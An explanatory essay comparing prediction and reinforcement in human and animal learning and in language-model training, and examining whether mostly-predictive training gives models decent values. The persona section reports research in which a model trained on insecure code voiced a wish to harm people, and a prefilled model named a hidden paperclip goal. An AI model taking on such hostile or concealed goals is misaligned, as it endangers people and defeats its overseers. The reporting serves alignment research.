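# Predictive learning and reinforcement in human brains and in language models

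## Predictive learning, imitation and reinforcement

Predictive learning and reinforcement learning are two ways a brain or a machine changes with experience. In predictive learning, the system predicts what it will see or hear next, then uses its error to improve later predictions. In reinforcement learning, it acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more or less likely to act that way again. People and other animals learn in both ways. Engineers also use both to build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and its developers then train it further with rewards. Because people wrote much of that text, a model that can continue it also picks up some of the ways people talk and judge. Whether heavier use of reward weakens those habits is an open question in AI safety.

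A three-year-old who hears her father say "damn" when he drops a plate may come to expect the word the next time something breaks, which is prediction. She may say it herself when she spills her milk, which is imitation. Her grandmother may then laugh, or her father may scold her, and either reaction will affect whether she says it again, which is reinforcement. Writers on brains and language models often conflate at least two of these.

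### Predicting the next token

*Predictive learning*, a chapter of an online neuroscience text, defines the term as learning from errors in predicting what happens next. Its great practical advantage is that it can use raw data. People had to label every picture for earlier image classifiers, whereas a text already shows what comes next at every position. The method is also called self-supervised learning because, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Speech and Language Processing*, "the natural sequence of words is its own supervision".

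A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Then the actual next token arrives, and the loss at that position is

loss = −log p(the token that came)

Jurafsky and Martin use the phrase "So long and thanks for all the" as an example. After "So long and thanks for", their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The next word is "all", so the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that word's probability, is 0.82. If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been 2.53. For the following word, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, for a loss of 0.26, and the average over the two positions is 0.54. Training changes all the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) slightly to lower this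 average.

Although the loss is a single number, it gives a separate correction to every candidate token at every position in the text. A model computes a raw score for each token before turning the scores into probabilities. The loss pushes the score of "all" up in proportion to 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, and pushes the scores of "the", "your" and "that" down in proportion to their probabilities of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

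*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an average loss of 0.98 for its largest model at the end of pretraining. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.38 for the token that actually came next. The loss depends on the text as well as the model, and it rose from 0.88 to 1.10 when the team switched to a new mix of data partway through.

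### Reward and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning starts from the learner's own behaviour. A language model generates a complete attempt at a task (a rollout), something scores it, and the score determines whether that attempt becomes more or less likely. The simplest version of the update, which goes back to Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm, is

change in weights ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log π(rollout)

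Here π(rollout) is the probability the model gave to its own attempt, and ∇ log π(rollout) is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. R is the reward and b is a baseline, most simply the average reward. The update makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that subtracting the baseline makes the update much less noisy without changing its expected value.

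Suppose the child has four spills in a week and says "damn" at two of them and "oops" at the other two. If the family laughs at "damn" (reward 1) and ignores "oops" (reward 0), the average reward is 0.5, so each "damn" gets a push of +0.5 and each "oops" a push of −0.5. If the family scolds her for "damn" instead (reward −1), the average is −0.5, so each "damn" gets a push of −0.5 and each "oops" a push of +0.5. "Oops" becomes more likely even though it earned no reward. The formula illustrates the limits of reward, whether or not a child's brain computes it. From the scolding, she can learn that "damn" was worse than her usual behaviour, but not what to say instead. The family also could not have rewarded or punished the word if she had never said it.

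The two formulas are closely related, because the log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the same quantities that next-token training raises. Next-token training on an example is therefore the policy-gradient update with the bracketed multiplier fixed at 1. It uses text from outside the model and always treats that text as correct, whereas in reinforcement the model writes the text and the multiplier can be negative.

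### Prediction without imitation

The child can learn to expect her father to say "damn" when a plate falls without ever saying it herself. She may even use that expectation to cover her ears before he says it.

In a language model, prediction and imitation nearly coincide. A program that assigns probabilities to the next token can also write, by drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it and repeating. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining in this way "magically transmutes observations into behavior". He holds that when a language model produces a skilful output, the explanation 99 per cent of the time is that a human would produce it in similar circumstances. In a more brain-like system, the explanation would be a plan that past and present rewards had made attractive. The 99 per cent is a judgement about the typical case, and it fits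 a freshly pretrained model better than one that has since had long reinforcement, but the underlying distinction seems right. Prediction becomes imitation only when someone samples from the model. Someone who only compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after a film review is using the same model purely as a predictor.

Reward can also drive imitation. According to an essay in Asterisk, young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise thousands of times, and their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it. The same circuits suppress this error signal when the bird sings to a mate. The bird learns to copy by something very like reinforcement, without an outside reward. If children copy speech for a similar reason, the child who repeats "damn" is already responding to an internal reward before anyone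 laughs. How far human imitation works this way is disputed, but a pretrained language model copies without any such reward.

### The training stages of a language model

Pretraining is the first and by far the broadest stage. The model learns from the next-token loss, usually on 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text or more, according to Lambert in *Lecture 1*. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens drawn from web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and many languages. Some of this text was synthetic. The team produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining across its models, so it is too simple to say that a model inherits its habits from people. Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. In Lambert's example, a base model was given the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It continued with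 George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a list on a web page might.

Mid-training uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. *K2-Horizon*'s largest model was trained on about 1.9 trillion further tokens of more carefully chosen text, with longer documents, more reasoning and records of AI agents at work. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to an OpenAI job description of mid-2024, and it is still loosely defined. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) counts any phase between pretraining and post-training, while Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, stress its purpose of strengthening chosen skills, such as mathematics and coding, without losing general competence. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 100 billion of mid-training,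 so mid-training used a little over one per cent as many tokens as pretraining, compared with roughly an eighth as many for *K2-Horizon*.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token loss as pretraining to example answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) compares the two objectives, which differ only in that pretraining sums the log-probabilities over the whole text, while SFT sums them over the answer, given the prompt. SFT is the purest case of imitation, because the model is trained to reproduce a good assistant's reply to each question. The replies need not come from people. The *K2-Horizon* team generated its SFT examples mainly with two other language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3.

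Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds reward to the training of language models. Annotators choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The predicted probability that one answer is preferred to the other depends on the difference between their scores. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method uses the scores to update the language model, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The reward in RLHF is therefore learned by predicting human judgements, although much of the feedback now comes from AI systems.

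In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running tests on a piece of code. In practice, RLVR is not sharply separated from RLHF. *K2-Horizon* used programmatic checks where it could and a language model as judge elsewhere, including for some mathematics and science. For questions that have an answer, one of its reward rules gave 1 for a correct reply, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for an admission of not knowing. When a question is recognizably answerable, this rule encourages the model to guess if its chance of being right exceeds one in four.

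Several common methods fall between imitation and reinforcement. In rejection sampling, developers generate many answers, keep the best-scoring ones and run ordinary SFT on them, so the model learns by imitating text selected by reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but learns from a stronger "teacher" model's annotations of them. Lambert emphasises in *Lecture 10* that it matters a good deal whether a model learns from a fixed dataset or from its own samples. This distinction is separate from whether the training uses reward.

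The order of the training stages also varies. *Instella-MoE* used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, then distillation. *K2-Horizon*'s largest model went through reinforcement learning directly after mid-training and SFT last, and two of its middle-sized models had no reinforcement learning stage.

### The brain's counterparts

The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is the leading candidate for the main site of predictive learning. In the account that *Predictive learning* favours, it projects a prediction onto the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus deep in the brain. About every 100 milliseconds, a burst of activity carrying what actually happened arrives there, and the change between the two states is the error. Predictive coding, the better-known rival, posits neurons dedicated to signalling the error, but unambiguous evidence for them is still missing. Reward learning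 centres on dopamine and the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei beneath the cortex that includes the striatum. Some dopamine neurons roughly track reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, which is similar to R − b in the formula above. Dopamine also carries other kinds of error. In Byrnes's framework, as Asterisk presents it, the hypothalamus and brainstem determine what counts as rewarding, and evolution largely hardwired them to favour such things as food, warmth, play and company. In the child's case, then, the cortex would learn when to expect "damn", the hypothalamus and brainstem would make her grandmother's laughter pleasant, and dopamine acting on the striatum would make her more likely to repeat the word. This is a rough map of heavily interconnected regions, and the essay itself calls the theory far from validated in its details.

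### What "relative weight" can mean

The "relative weight" of prediction and reinforcement can refer to their share of the data, of computation, of information, of change in the learner, or of influence on behaviour, and there is no reason to expect these measures to agree. For example, a child may hear "damn" a hundred times, be scolded once for saying it, and then stop saying it at the table. Prediction accounts for a hundred times as many events as reinforcement here, but the scolding has more influence on what she says at dinner.

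The largest *K2-Horizon* model shows how much pretraining and reinforcement can differ in scale. Its team trained five specialist copies by reinforcement and then merged them. The office-work specialist practised on 5,600 tasks, whereas pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens. The whole reinforcement stage took 4.7 days, with the specialists training in parallel. Each attempt at an office task ran to roughly 30,000 tokens and received a single score, while pretraining would have supplied a correction at every token. Reinforcement also changed the weights only modestly. In the matrices the team examined, the main directions (singular vectors) turned by a median of 1.6 to 3.8 degrees, depending on the specialist.

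Reinforcement can, however, change a model's behaviour substantially. Before reinforcement, 32.2 per cent of the office-work specialist's rollouts contained at least one invalid tool call, meaning a garbled command or one naming a tool that did not exist. Reinforcement cut this to 0.10 per cent, and nearly all of the fall came within the first 30 training steps. The tool-use specialist made almost no such errors to begin with, because the base model already wrote its commands correctly, and its average task score rose only from 47.3 to 53.0 per cent.

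## The argument from similar training in people and language models

The comparison between human and machine learning matters to AI safety largely because of one hopeful argument. Most people grow up with values that others can live with. If language models learn in roughly the way people do, mostly by prediction with some learning from reward, they may end up with decent values too. An older analogy that compared machine learning to a cake gave prediction and reward similar proportions, but it was not about values.

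### LeCun's cake

At the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2016, Facebook's AI chief Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, was the bulk of the cake. Supervised learning from human labels was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), LeCun later replaced "unsupervised" with the narrower term "self-supervised".

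The sizes come from how much the learner has to predict. In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, LeCun (2022) put pure reinforcement at "a few bits for some samples", because the machine predicts only a single number that arrives once in a while. He put supervised learning at 10 to 10,000 bits per sample and self-supervised learning, such as predicting the next frames of a video, at millions. LeCun reasons that the more a machine has to predict, the larger it can be when trained.

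The gap is smaller for text but still large. *K2-Horizon*'s final pretraining loss of 0.98 converts to about 1.4 bits per token, so a thousand tokens contain roughly 1,400 bits that the model failed to predict, whereas a pass-or-fail reward on a whole attempt carries at most one bit.

Reinforcement learning researchers objected to the comparison of reinforcement to a single cherry on a cake. A group at DeepMind responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, and in 2017 Pieter Abbeel of UC Berkeley showed that picture in a talk on Hindsight Experience Replay, a method that treats the result of an attempt as if it had been the goal. A robot arm that aims for one spot and hits another gets no reward for the spot it missed, but it can still learn how to reach the one it hit. The number of bits in reinforcement therefore depends on how engineers set up the reward.

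LeCun meant the cake analogy to describe animals as well as machines. At a 2020 conference session, LeCun said that "most of what we learn as humans" is self-supervised (VentureBeat, 2020). LeCun gave the example of driving, which most people learn in about 30 hours because they already know how objects move, whereas a reinforcement learner starting from nothing has to make thousands of mistakes. This is a fairly good argument about where learners get their information, but it doesn't predict what they will use that information for. An ambulance driver and a getaway driver know the same physics, and both presumably learned most of it by watching.

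### Pope's comparison

Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, extended the comparison to values in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. He thinks most cognition in both brains and language models comes from prediction, with "a little bit of RL on top" that steers it in useful directions.

Pope wants AI training to resemble human learning because nobody can write down everything people value, so engineers who work from a written list will leave things out. Pope gives the example of copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the image, but a second painter may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint without being asked to. Training an AI by the process that gave people their values might likewise carry over parts of those values that nobody has noticed.

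Pope also suggests how learning to predict text could give a model human values. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building first imagines a fire crew rescuing her. They don't think of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. Pope counts this bias, which affects which plans come to mind before the person compares any, as one part of human values. The other part is the ability to compare plans and prefer one. A model that has learned to continue human text should have at least some of the first part, since it writes the sort of plans that people write.

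Pope's own theory of values gives reward a much larger role than the cherry comparison suggests. In shard theory, which Pope developed with Alex Turner, a value is an influence on decisions that forms through reward and becomes active in particular situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. If values form mainly like this, reinforcement could supply most of what people care about even if prediction supplies most of what they know. A large share of prediction in training would then give little reassurance about the values that result.

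Later in 2023 Nora Belrose and Pope published the essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes its passage on raising children. Parents can't observe or edit a child's synapses, so they use role models, rewards and punishments, yet "most people do assimilate the values of their culture pretty well". Belrose and Pope expect developers to instil values more easily than parents do, because developers can read and adjust every weight in a model. They also argue that values must be fairly simple, because children learn them within a few years. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* objects that a model could learn what people value without coming to care about it.

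Most of that case would still hold if the proportion of training that is predictive turned out not to matter. Belrose and Pope treat reward as one of the developers' tools, and access to the weights is useful whatever the mix of prediction and reinforcement. The argument from proportion is closer to what Pope said in the interview, though even there it has to be partly reconstructed from his remarks.

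### The five premises

The argument starts from the observation that most people acquire decent values, and adds five premises:

1. People learn mostly by prediction.
2. Language models also learn mostly by prediction.
3. The proportion of prediction to reinforcement affects which values result, and a large share of prediction favours decent ones.
4. Prediction does the same work in people as in language models, and so does reinforcement.
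5. The proportion will stay roughly the same as training methods change.

If all five hold, future language models have a fair chance of acquiring decent values as well.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims about different systems, so either could be false even if the other is true, and both need a measure. Premise 2 was easy to accept in 2023, when pretraining dominated both the data and the computation, and it still holds for *K2-Horizon* when measured in tokens. Premise 1 is harder to check because nobody has a record of every reward in a child's life, including the internal ones. Experiments in which animals learn without reward support it, but they don't give a percentage.

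The third premise does not follow from the first two, because LeCun's figures make it plausible that most *information* comes from prediction, while premise 3 is about influence on *values*.

Premise 3 carries most of the weight, and I would not call its support strong.

If the mix of predictive learning and reinforcement shapes a learner's values, changing only the mix should change those values. We can't observe such a controlled change in human lives. Kind people and cruel people presumably learned with a similar mix, so the mix is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

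The content of the rewards is a more obvious candidate. Suppose the child who says "damn" also snatches a toy from her brother. One family might laugh, while another might scold her. Even if she heard the same amount of speech and got the same number of reactions in either family, she would probably learn different things about snatching. Byrnes thinks this gives families too much credit. In his view, evolved drives make children want to fit in and copy role models, and crediting parents for their children growing up to be kind is almost as absurd as crediting them for their children's four-chambered hearts. *Some quick thoughts* describes an imaginary alien child whose inborn drives make it enjoy sorting pebbles. Rewards could teach that child a human language without making it any less keen on sorting pebbles.

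Language models provide better evidence, because developers can vary their training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses experiments in which researchers trained a model on examples of insecure code. The model then expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. When researchers kept the same code but changed the user's request to ask explicitly for insecure code, the broad hostility did not appear. Neither version needs any added reinforcement. The resulting values differed because the same answer implied a different kind of character depending on the request.

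Marks and colleagues explain this by supposing that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Picking one character out of a million equally likely ones takes only about 20 bits of information, so a tiny share of training could in principle determine which character's values the model displays. Some of the available characters are bad. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a common one in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal, and think the model drew on AI characters in its pretraining text.

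The proportion of reinforcement could still matter at the extremes. A little reinforcement might select a human-like character, while a great deal might produce dispositions that no character in the training text had. Premise 3 would then be true only above some threshold, which nobody has located.

Premise 4, that each kind of learning plays the same role in both systems, allows us to apply conclusions about people to models. It could be false even if the other four premises were true. Byrnes rejects it for prediction, because people imitate others when they want to, while a pretrained model imitates automatically. He also thinks the rewards differ, because RLHF approximates the preferences of adults, which differ from the innate drives that helped form them, much as an adult's sense of humour differs from whatever brain circuit first triggers laughter.

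Pope also concedes several differences. Infants probably have an inborn tendency to look at faces, which affects what they learn but is neither prediction nor reward. Human reward operates throughout life, whereas developers usually add reinforcement to a language model late in training. In the example most awkward for Pope's argument, experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the experimenters then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although its water had never rewarded them. Pope attributes this to an inborn circuit that can find whatever the rat has learned to associate with salt and make it attractive when the body needs salt.

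Pope thinks engineers can do something similar by labelling passages of pretraining text as good or bad and later prompting the model for the good kind. He calls this essentially reinforcement throughout pretraining, but in the terms used here it is closer to prediction, since the model still learns to continue text and the label is part of its input. An estimate of the "proportion" can therefore depend heavily on definitions.

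Premise 5 is a forecast, and it could fail even if everything before it is true. The argument would then apply to the models of 2023 but not to their successors. The premise could fail if a different kind of AI replaces language models. Byrnes expects powerful future systems to be more brain-like, with reinforcement at their centre, and argues that evidence from language models would then be worthless. It could also fail if language models themselves receive more reinforcement. Dan Roberts of OpenAI projected in a 2025 talk that reinforcement would come to use more computation than predictive training, according to BestHub's *Can Scaling Reinforcement Learning Turn AI Models into Real Thinkers?*. Premise 5 might then fail when measured by computation and still hold when measured by information.

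### The argument in reverse

If a large share of prediction protects a model's values, a growing share of reinforcement is a reason to worry about those values. This mirror-image argument keeps premise 3 and denies premise 5. It doesn't strictly require evidence about people, because someone could train otherwise similar models with different amounts of reinforcement and compare their values. A clear result would support premise 3 for models, whatever happens in brains. But anyone who believes premise 3 because of how people turn out still needs premises 1 and 4.

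Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account of the work by Marks and colleagues, raises a version of the worry. Models first learn to simulate personas during pretraining, so longer and more intensive post-training might make AIs less persona-like. Anthropic says post-training scaled up substantially during 2025 and expects the trend to continue. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* connects this to *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which training for agency starts to have a significant effect as it comes to use more compute than pretraining.

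The growth of post-training is not a direct measure of reinforcement, because post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, which is imitation. A model could also become less like a human character without behaving worse. Concluding that its values would be worse requires a further claim about what reinforcement puts in place of the inherited dispositions, which the fuller argument about dilution tries to supply.

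Someone who takes comfort from premise 3 can't easily dismiss the warning. They would have to show that the share of reinforcement isn't really growing, or that it remains below the level at which it does harm. They could also reply that developers will reward good behaviour, but then they would be relying on what is rewarded and no longer on the share of reinforcement. Someone who rejects premise 3 should not be persuaded by either version of the argument. In their view, the outcome depends on what the text contained and what the rewards favoured, so a model could turn out well or badly whether it had very little reinforcement or a great deal.

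## How much human and animal learning happens without reward

Premise 1 of the argument from similar training is that people learn mostly by prediction. Psychologists and neuroscientists can investigate it by letting an animal or a person look, listen or wander about without reward, and then measuring what has changed. These experiments test for learning without reward, which is broader than learning by prediction, because a brain might also pick up patterns just by strengthening the connections between cells that are active at the same time, without any prediction or error.

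### Latent learning in rats

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze. The first group found food at the end from the first day and got steadily faster. The second never found any and improved only a little. The third found no food until the eleventh day. According to *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory for events, the third group then caught up with the first and ran even faster. These rats had apparently been learning the layout during the days without food, when they had no reason to hurry. Psychologists call this latent learning.

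It is less clear than many textbooks suggest that the rats learned without reward. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found a persistent error, the claim that these experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary. *Tell me why* describes getting out of the maze as a small reward. If that reward was enough to teach a rat the route, the food on day eleven may only have motivated the rat to run it.

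This objection is harder to apply to some animals in the wild. *Statistical learning* (Aslin and Saffran, 2025) gives the example of bumblebees, which survey their surroundings before they have found any pollen and later use what they learned to get back to the hive. Female zebra finches never sing, but as hatchlings they memorise their father's song, and months later the memory helps them find a mate of their own species.

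### Mouse visual cortex with and without reward

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, made a similar comparison in mice while recording their brain activity. Each mouse ran on a floating ball with its head held still, surrounded by screens that showed one of two virtual corridors, each four metres long. Pieces of a photograph covered the walls, for example leaves in one corridor and circles in the other.

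Thirsty mice in the task group could get a drop of water in only one of the two corridors, after a sound that came at a random point along it. After about two weeks they were licking in that corridor before the sound, so they evidently expected the water. Mice in the unrewarded group ran through the same corridors, with the same sounds, for about as long, but they weren't thirsty and got no water. A control group ran through corridors with plain gratings on the walls, which separated the effect of the pictures from the effect of running through a virtual corridor.

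The microscope picked up between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons in each recording. For each neuron, the researchers calculated how well its activity distinguished the two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ((σ₁ + σ₂) / 2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in each corridor, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. A neuron counted as selective if d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction. This threshold is fairly low. A neuron with an average activity of 1.0 in the leaf corridor and 0.7 in the circle corridor, and a standard deviation of 1 in both, would just meet it.

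After learning, many more neurons were selective in the medial higher visual areas, which lie beyond the primary visual cortex, towards the midline of the brain. The increase was similar in the task mice and the unrewarded mice, but absent in mice that had seen only gratings. The lateral areas showed no such increase in either the task mice or the unrewarded mice, and the share of selective neurons in the primary visual cortex hardly changed. Neuroscientists have usually attributed changes like these to training because they accompany better performance, but in this experiment running past the pictures without reward was enough to produce most of them.

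The researchers also introduced a second piece of the leaf photograph and never gave water with it. The task mice licked when they saw it at first, probably because the two pieces looked alike, but stopped after about another week of training. By then their neural responses to the two leaf pictures, which are similar in untrained mice, had become more distinct. The responses of the unrewarded mice had also become more distinct, although these mice had never received water with either picture.

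One signal did depend on reward. In the task mice only, a group of neurons in the anterior visual areas became active in the rewarded corridor and went quiet when the water came. Their activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick. When the second leaf picture was new, these neurons were more active on trials where the mouse licked than when it didn't, while the medial neurons showed no such difference. After the mice learned that this picture never brought water, the signal was suppressed in its corridor. Zhong and colleagues interpret the signal as a prediction of reward.

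To test whether the changes that occurred without reward were useful, Zhong and colleagues trained 23 more mice without recording from their brains. Eleven first spent ten days running through the picture corridors without reward, seven did the same with gratings, and five had no exposure to corridors. All then trained with water rewards for five days. The mice that already knew the pictures learned much faster. The other two groups could not tell the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick for water, but by the fifth day all three groups did well. Seeing the pictures beforehand therefore sped up learning but did not obviously improve the mice's final performance, at least within a week and on a fairly easy task.

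The results from the mice exposed to gratings remove most of the objection to the maze experiment. Those mice ran too, so the pleasure of running can't explain why only the picture mice changed. Running may well have been a pleasure for the animals, and the researchers had removed the running wheels from the recorded mice's cages in the hope that they would run longer on the ball. The main weakness is that the comparison of selective neurons used only four task mice, nine unrewarded mice and three grating mice. The experiment also tested only visual learning.

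### Infants and syllables

Language is a better test of premise 1 because people learn it and language models learn from it. Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so an infant has to work out where each word ends. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants could do this from the order of the syllables alone.

They played 24 infants two minutes of synthetic speech in a flat voice. It consisted of four made-up words of three syllables each, 180 words in all, run together as in "bidakupadotigolabubidaku". The only clue to the word boundaries was the transitional probability, which is

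P(next syllable | this syllable) = count of the pair ÷ count of this syllable

Within a word, the probability of the next syllable was always 1.0; for example, "da" always followed "bi". At the end of a word, the probability fell to 0.33, because any of the other three words could come next. If a language model learned this stream perfectly, its loss would jump to about 1.10 on the first syllable of each word and fall to 0 on the other two.

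The infants then heard one three-syllable string at a time, repeated for as long as they looked at a blinking light. They listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in a new order. Another 24 infants took a harder test, which compared the words with strings that joined the end of one word to the start of another. These infants had heard both during the two minutes, but the joined strings less often. They listened to the joined strings for an average of 7.60 seconds and to the words for 6.77. Both differences are under a second but statistically significant, and infants commonly listen longer to what is new to them.

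The harder test does not show whether the infants had learned the probabilities or just which strings occurred most often. Aslin and Saffran write that later studies confirmed that learners use transitional probabilities, though they can also use plain frequency. Other researchers have since found similar learning with tones, shapes and visual scenes.

Outside the laboratory, too, reward seems to play a modest part in how children learn their first language. By 12 months they know its speech sounds just from hearing them, and parents rarely correct their grammatical mistakes. Other people's reactions have more influence on the sounds infants make. When adults respond promptly to an infant's babbling, it becomes more like adult speech.

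### Adults learning an artificial language

Adults in a language class get far more correction than infants do, so feedback might dominate their learning. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, taught 102 Mandarin-speaking adults Brocanto2, a 13-word miniature language that describes moves in a board game. Without being told the rules, participants heard a phrase or sentence, judged whether it was grammatical, and saw a tick or a cross. They did this for seven days, with brain scans on the first day and a test on new sentences on the last.

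The researchers then trained small language models, each with two layers and about 15 million weights, on the same language. One learned to predict the next token, another learned from correct answers to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a third learned both tasks. As a control, the researchers used policy-gradient reinforcement to train another model to make the same grammaticality judgements.

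The researchers compared each model with each learner's brain by measuring how differently the two responded to every pair of sentences. If the same pairs produce the largest differences in both, the model and the brain organise the language in a similar way. The prediction model matched the brain best, even though the people were doing a task built around feedback. It accounted for the largest share of the variation that only one model could explain, and it did significantly better than the other models in 8 of 12 brain networks.

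The feedback model explained better than the prediction model why some people learned more than others. Early answers alone predicted final test scores with a correlation of 0.27. Adding first-day brain activity that matched the feedback model raised the correlation to 0.43, while adding activity that matched the prediction model did not improve it significantly. The direct comparison between the two was only just significant (p = 0.047).

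The policy-gradient model judged grammar correctly about 96 per cent of the time but showed no significant match with the brain. Yang and colleagues say only that this result constrains the particular models they tested, not that people don't learn language from reward. The successful "feedback" model isn't evidence for reward either. When there are only two possible answers, marking one wrong also reveals the right one, so the model was learning from labels.

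There are other reasons for caution. The prediction model saw only grammatical sentences, while the feedback model also saw ungrammatical ones, so the two differed in more than what they were trained to do. A match between a model and a brain also doesn't show how the brain came to be organised that way. The adults already spoke one language fluently and had studied English, while the models were trained from scratch.

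### Prediction as a theory of the cortex

So far there is good evidence for learning without reward, but weaker evidence that it works by prediction. Zhong and colleagues call what they found unsupervised learning and leave open which theory explains it.

In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly (2026) defends the theory that the cortex learns from the change between a predicted and an actual state at the pulvinar. Each cycle of prediction and outcome lasts about 200 milliseconds. Because cortical areas excite each other in both directions, any change at the pulvinar spreads back through them. The change in each neuron's activity from prediction to outcome then approximates the correction it would get from backpropagation, the method engineers use to work out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error.

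The theory predicts that a synapse, the connection between two neurons, will strengthen if activity rises between the two halves of the cycle and weaken if it falls. O'Reilly reports a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues that stimulated pairs of connected neurons at 25 or 50 pulses a second in each half. Going from 25 to 50 strengthened the connection, going from 50 to 25 weakened it, and a steady rate of either 25 or 50 left it unchanged. Hebbian learning, the older idea that neurons which are active together become more strongly connected, predicts that the steady rate of 50 should have strengthened the connection, because it involved the most activity.

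Much of this is disputed. Since Francis Crick published a sceptical paper in 1989, many scientists have doubted that the brain can do anything like backpropagation. Predictive coding remains a rival account of how the cortex signals its errors, and some neuroscientists still favour Hebbian learning, which O'Reilly rejects because it can't effectively train networks with many layers. O'Reilly's main argument is that backpropagation is the only method known to scale to something like human intelligence. That is largely an argument from engineering, and evolution may have found a different method from the one that works best on computer chips. The proposed chemistry is also partly conjecture, since it requires one enzyme in the synapse to respond faster than another. O'Reilly calls the paper's conclusion "deliberately provocative" and accepts that it needs much more testing.

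Artificial networks offer a more indirect test. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) trained image networks in different ways and measured how well each predicted the responses of real neurons in mice. The best predictors had learned without labels, by treating each picture as its own category or by matching altered copies of a picture. In one design, the untrained network scored 32.8 per cent, training with labels raised this to 36.2, and the best label-free method reached 39.5, so most of the match was present before training. In primates, earlier work had found that networks trained with and without labels matched neurons roughly equally well. The mouse results count against training with labels as a model of how mice learn to see, but they give O'Reilly's theory little direct support because the best methods don't predict what comes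 next.

### How reward selects what there is to predict

Learning without reward still depends on where the animal goes. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an older experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored a maze without food, and each trial ended when they reached the place where food would later be. Other rats explored for just as long, but the experimenters took them out from wherever they were. When the food arrived, both groups learned faster than rats new to the maze, but those whose trials had ended at the food's future location did best.

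Rats in a pool behaved similarly. Experimenters repeatedly placed some rats at the wrong location for a hidden platform. These rats at first took longer to find the platform than rats new to the pool, but once they had learned its correct location, they soon overtook the new rats.

Menezes and colleagues explain such results with the successor representation, a table of predictions about where the animal will go. For each place s and each other place s′, M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to s′ that the animal can expect after being at s, with later visits counting for less. The animal can learn this table by correcting its errors about where it ends up, so it needs no reward. When a reward R appears somewhere, the value of being at s is

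value(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

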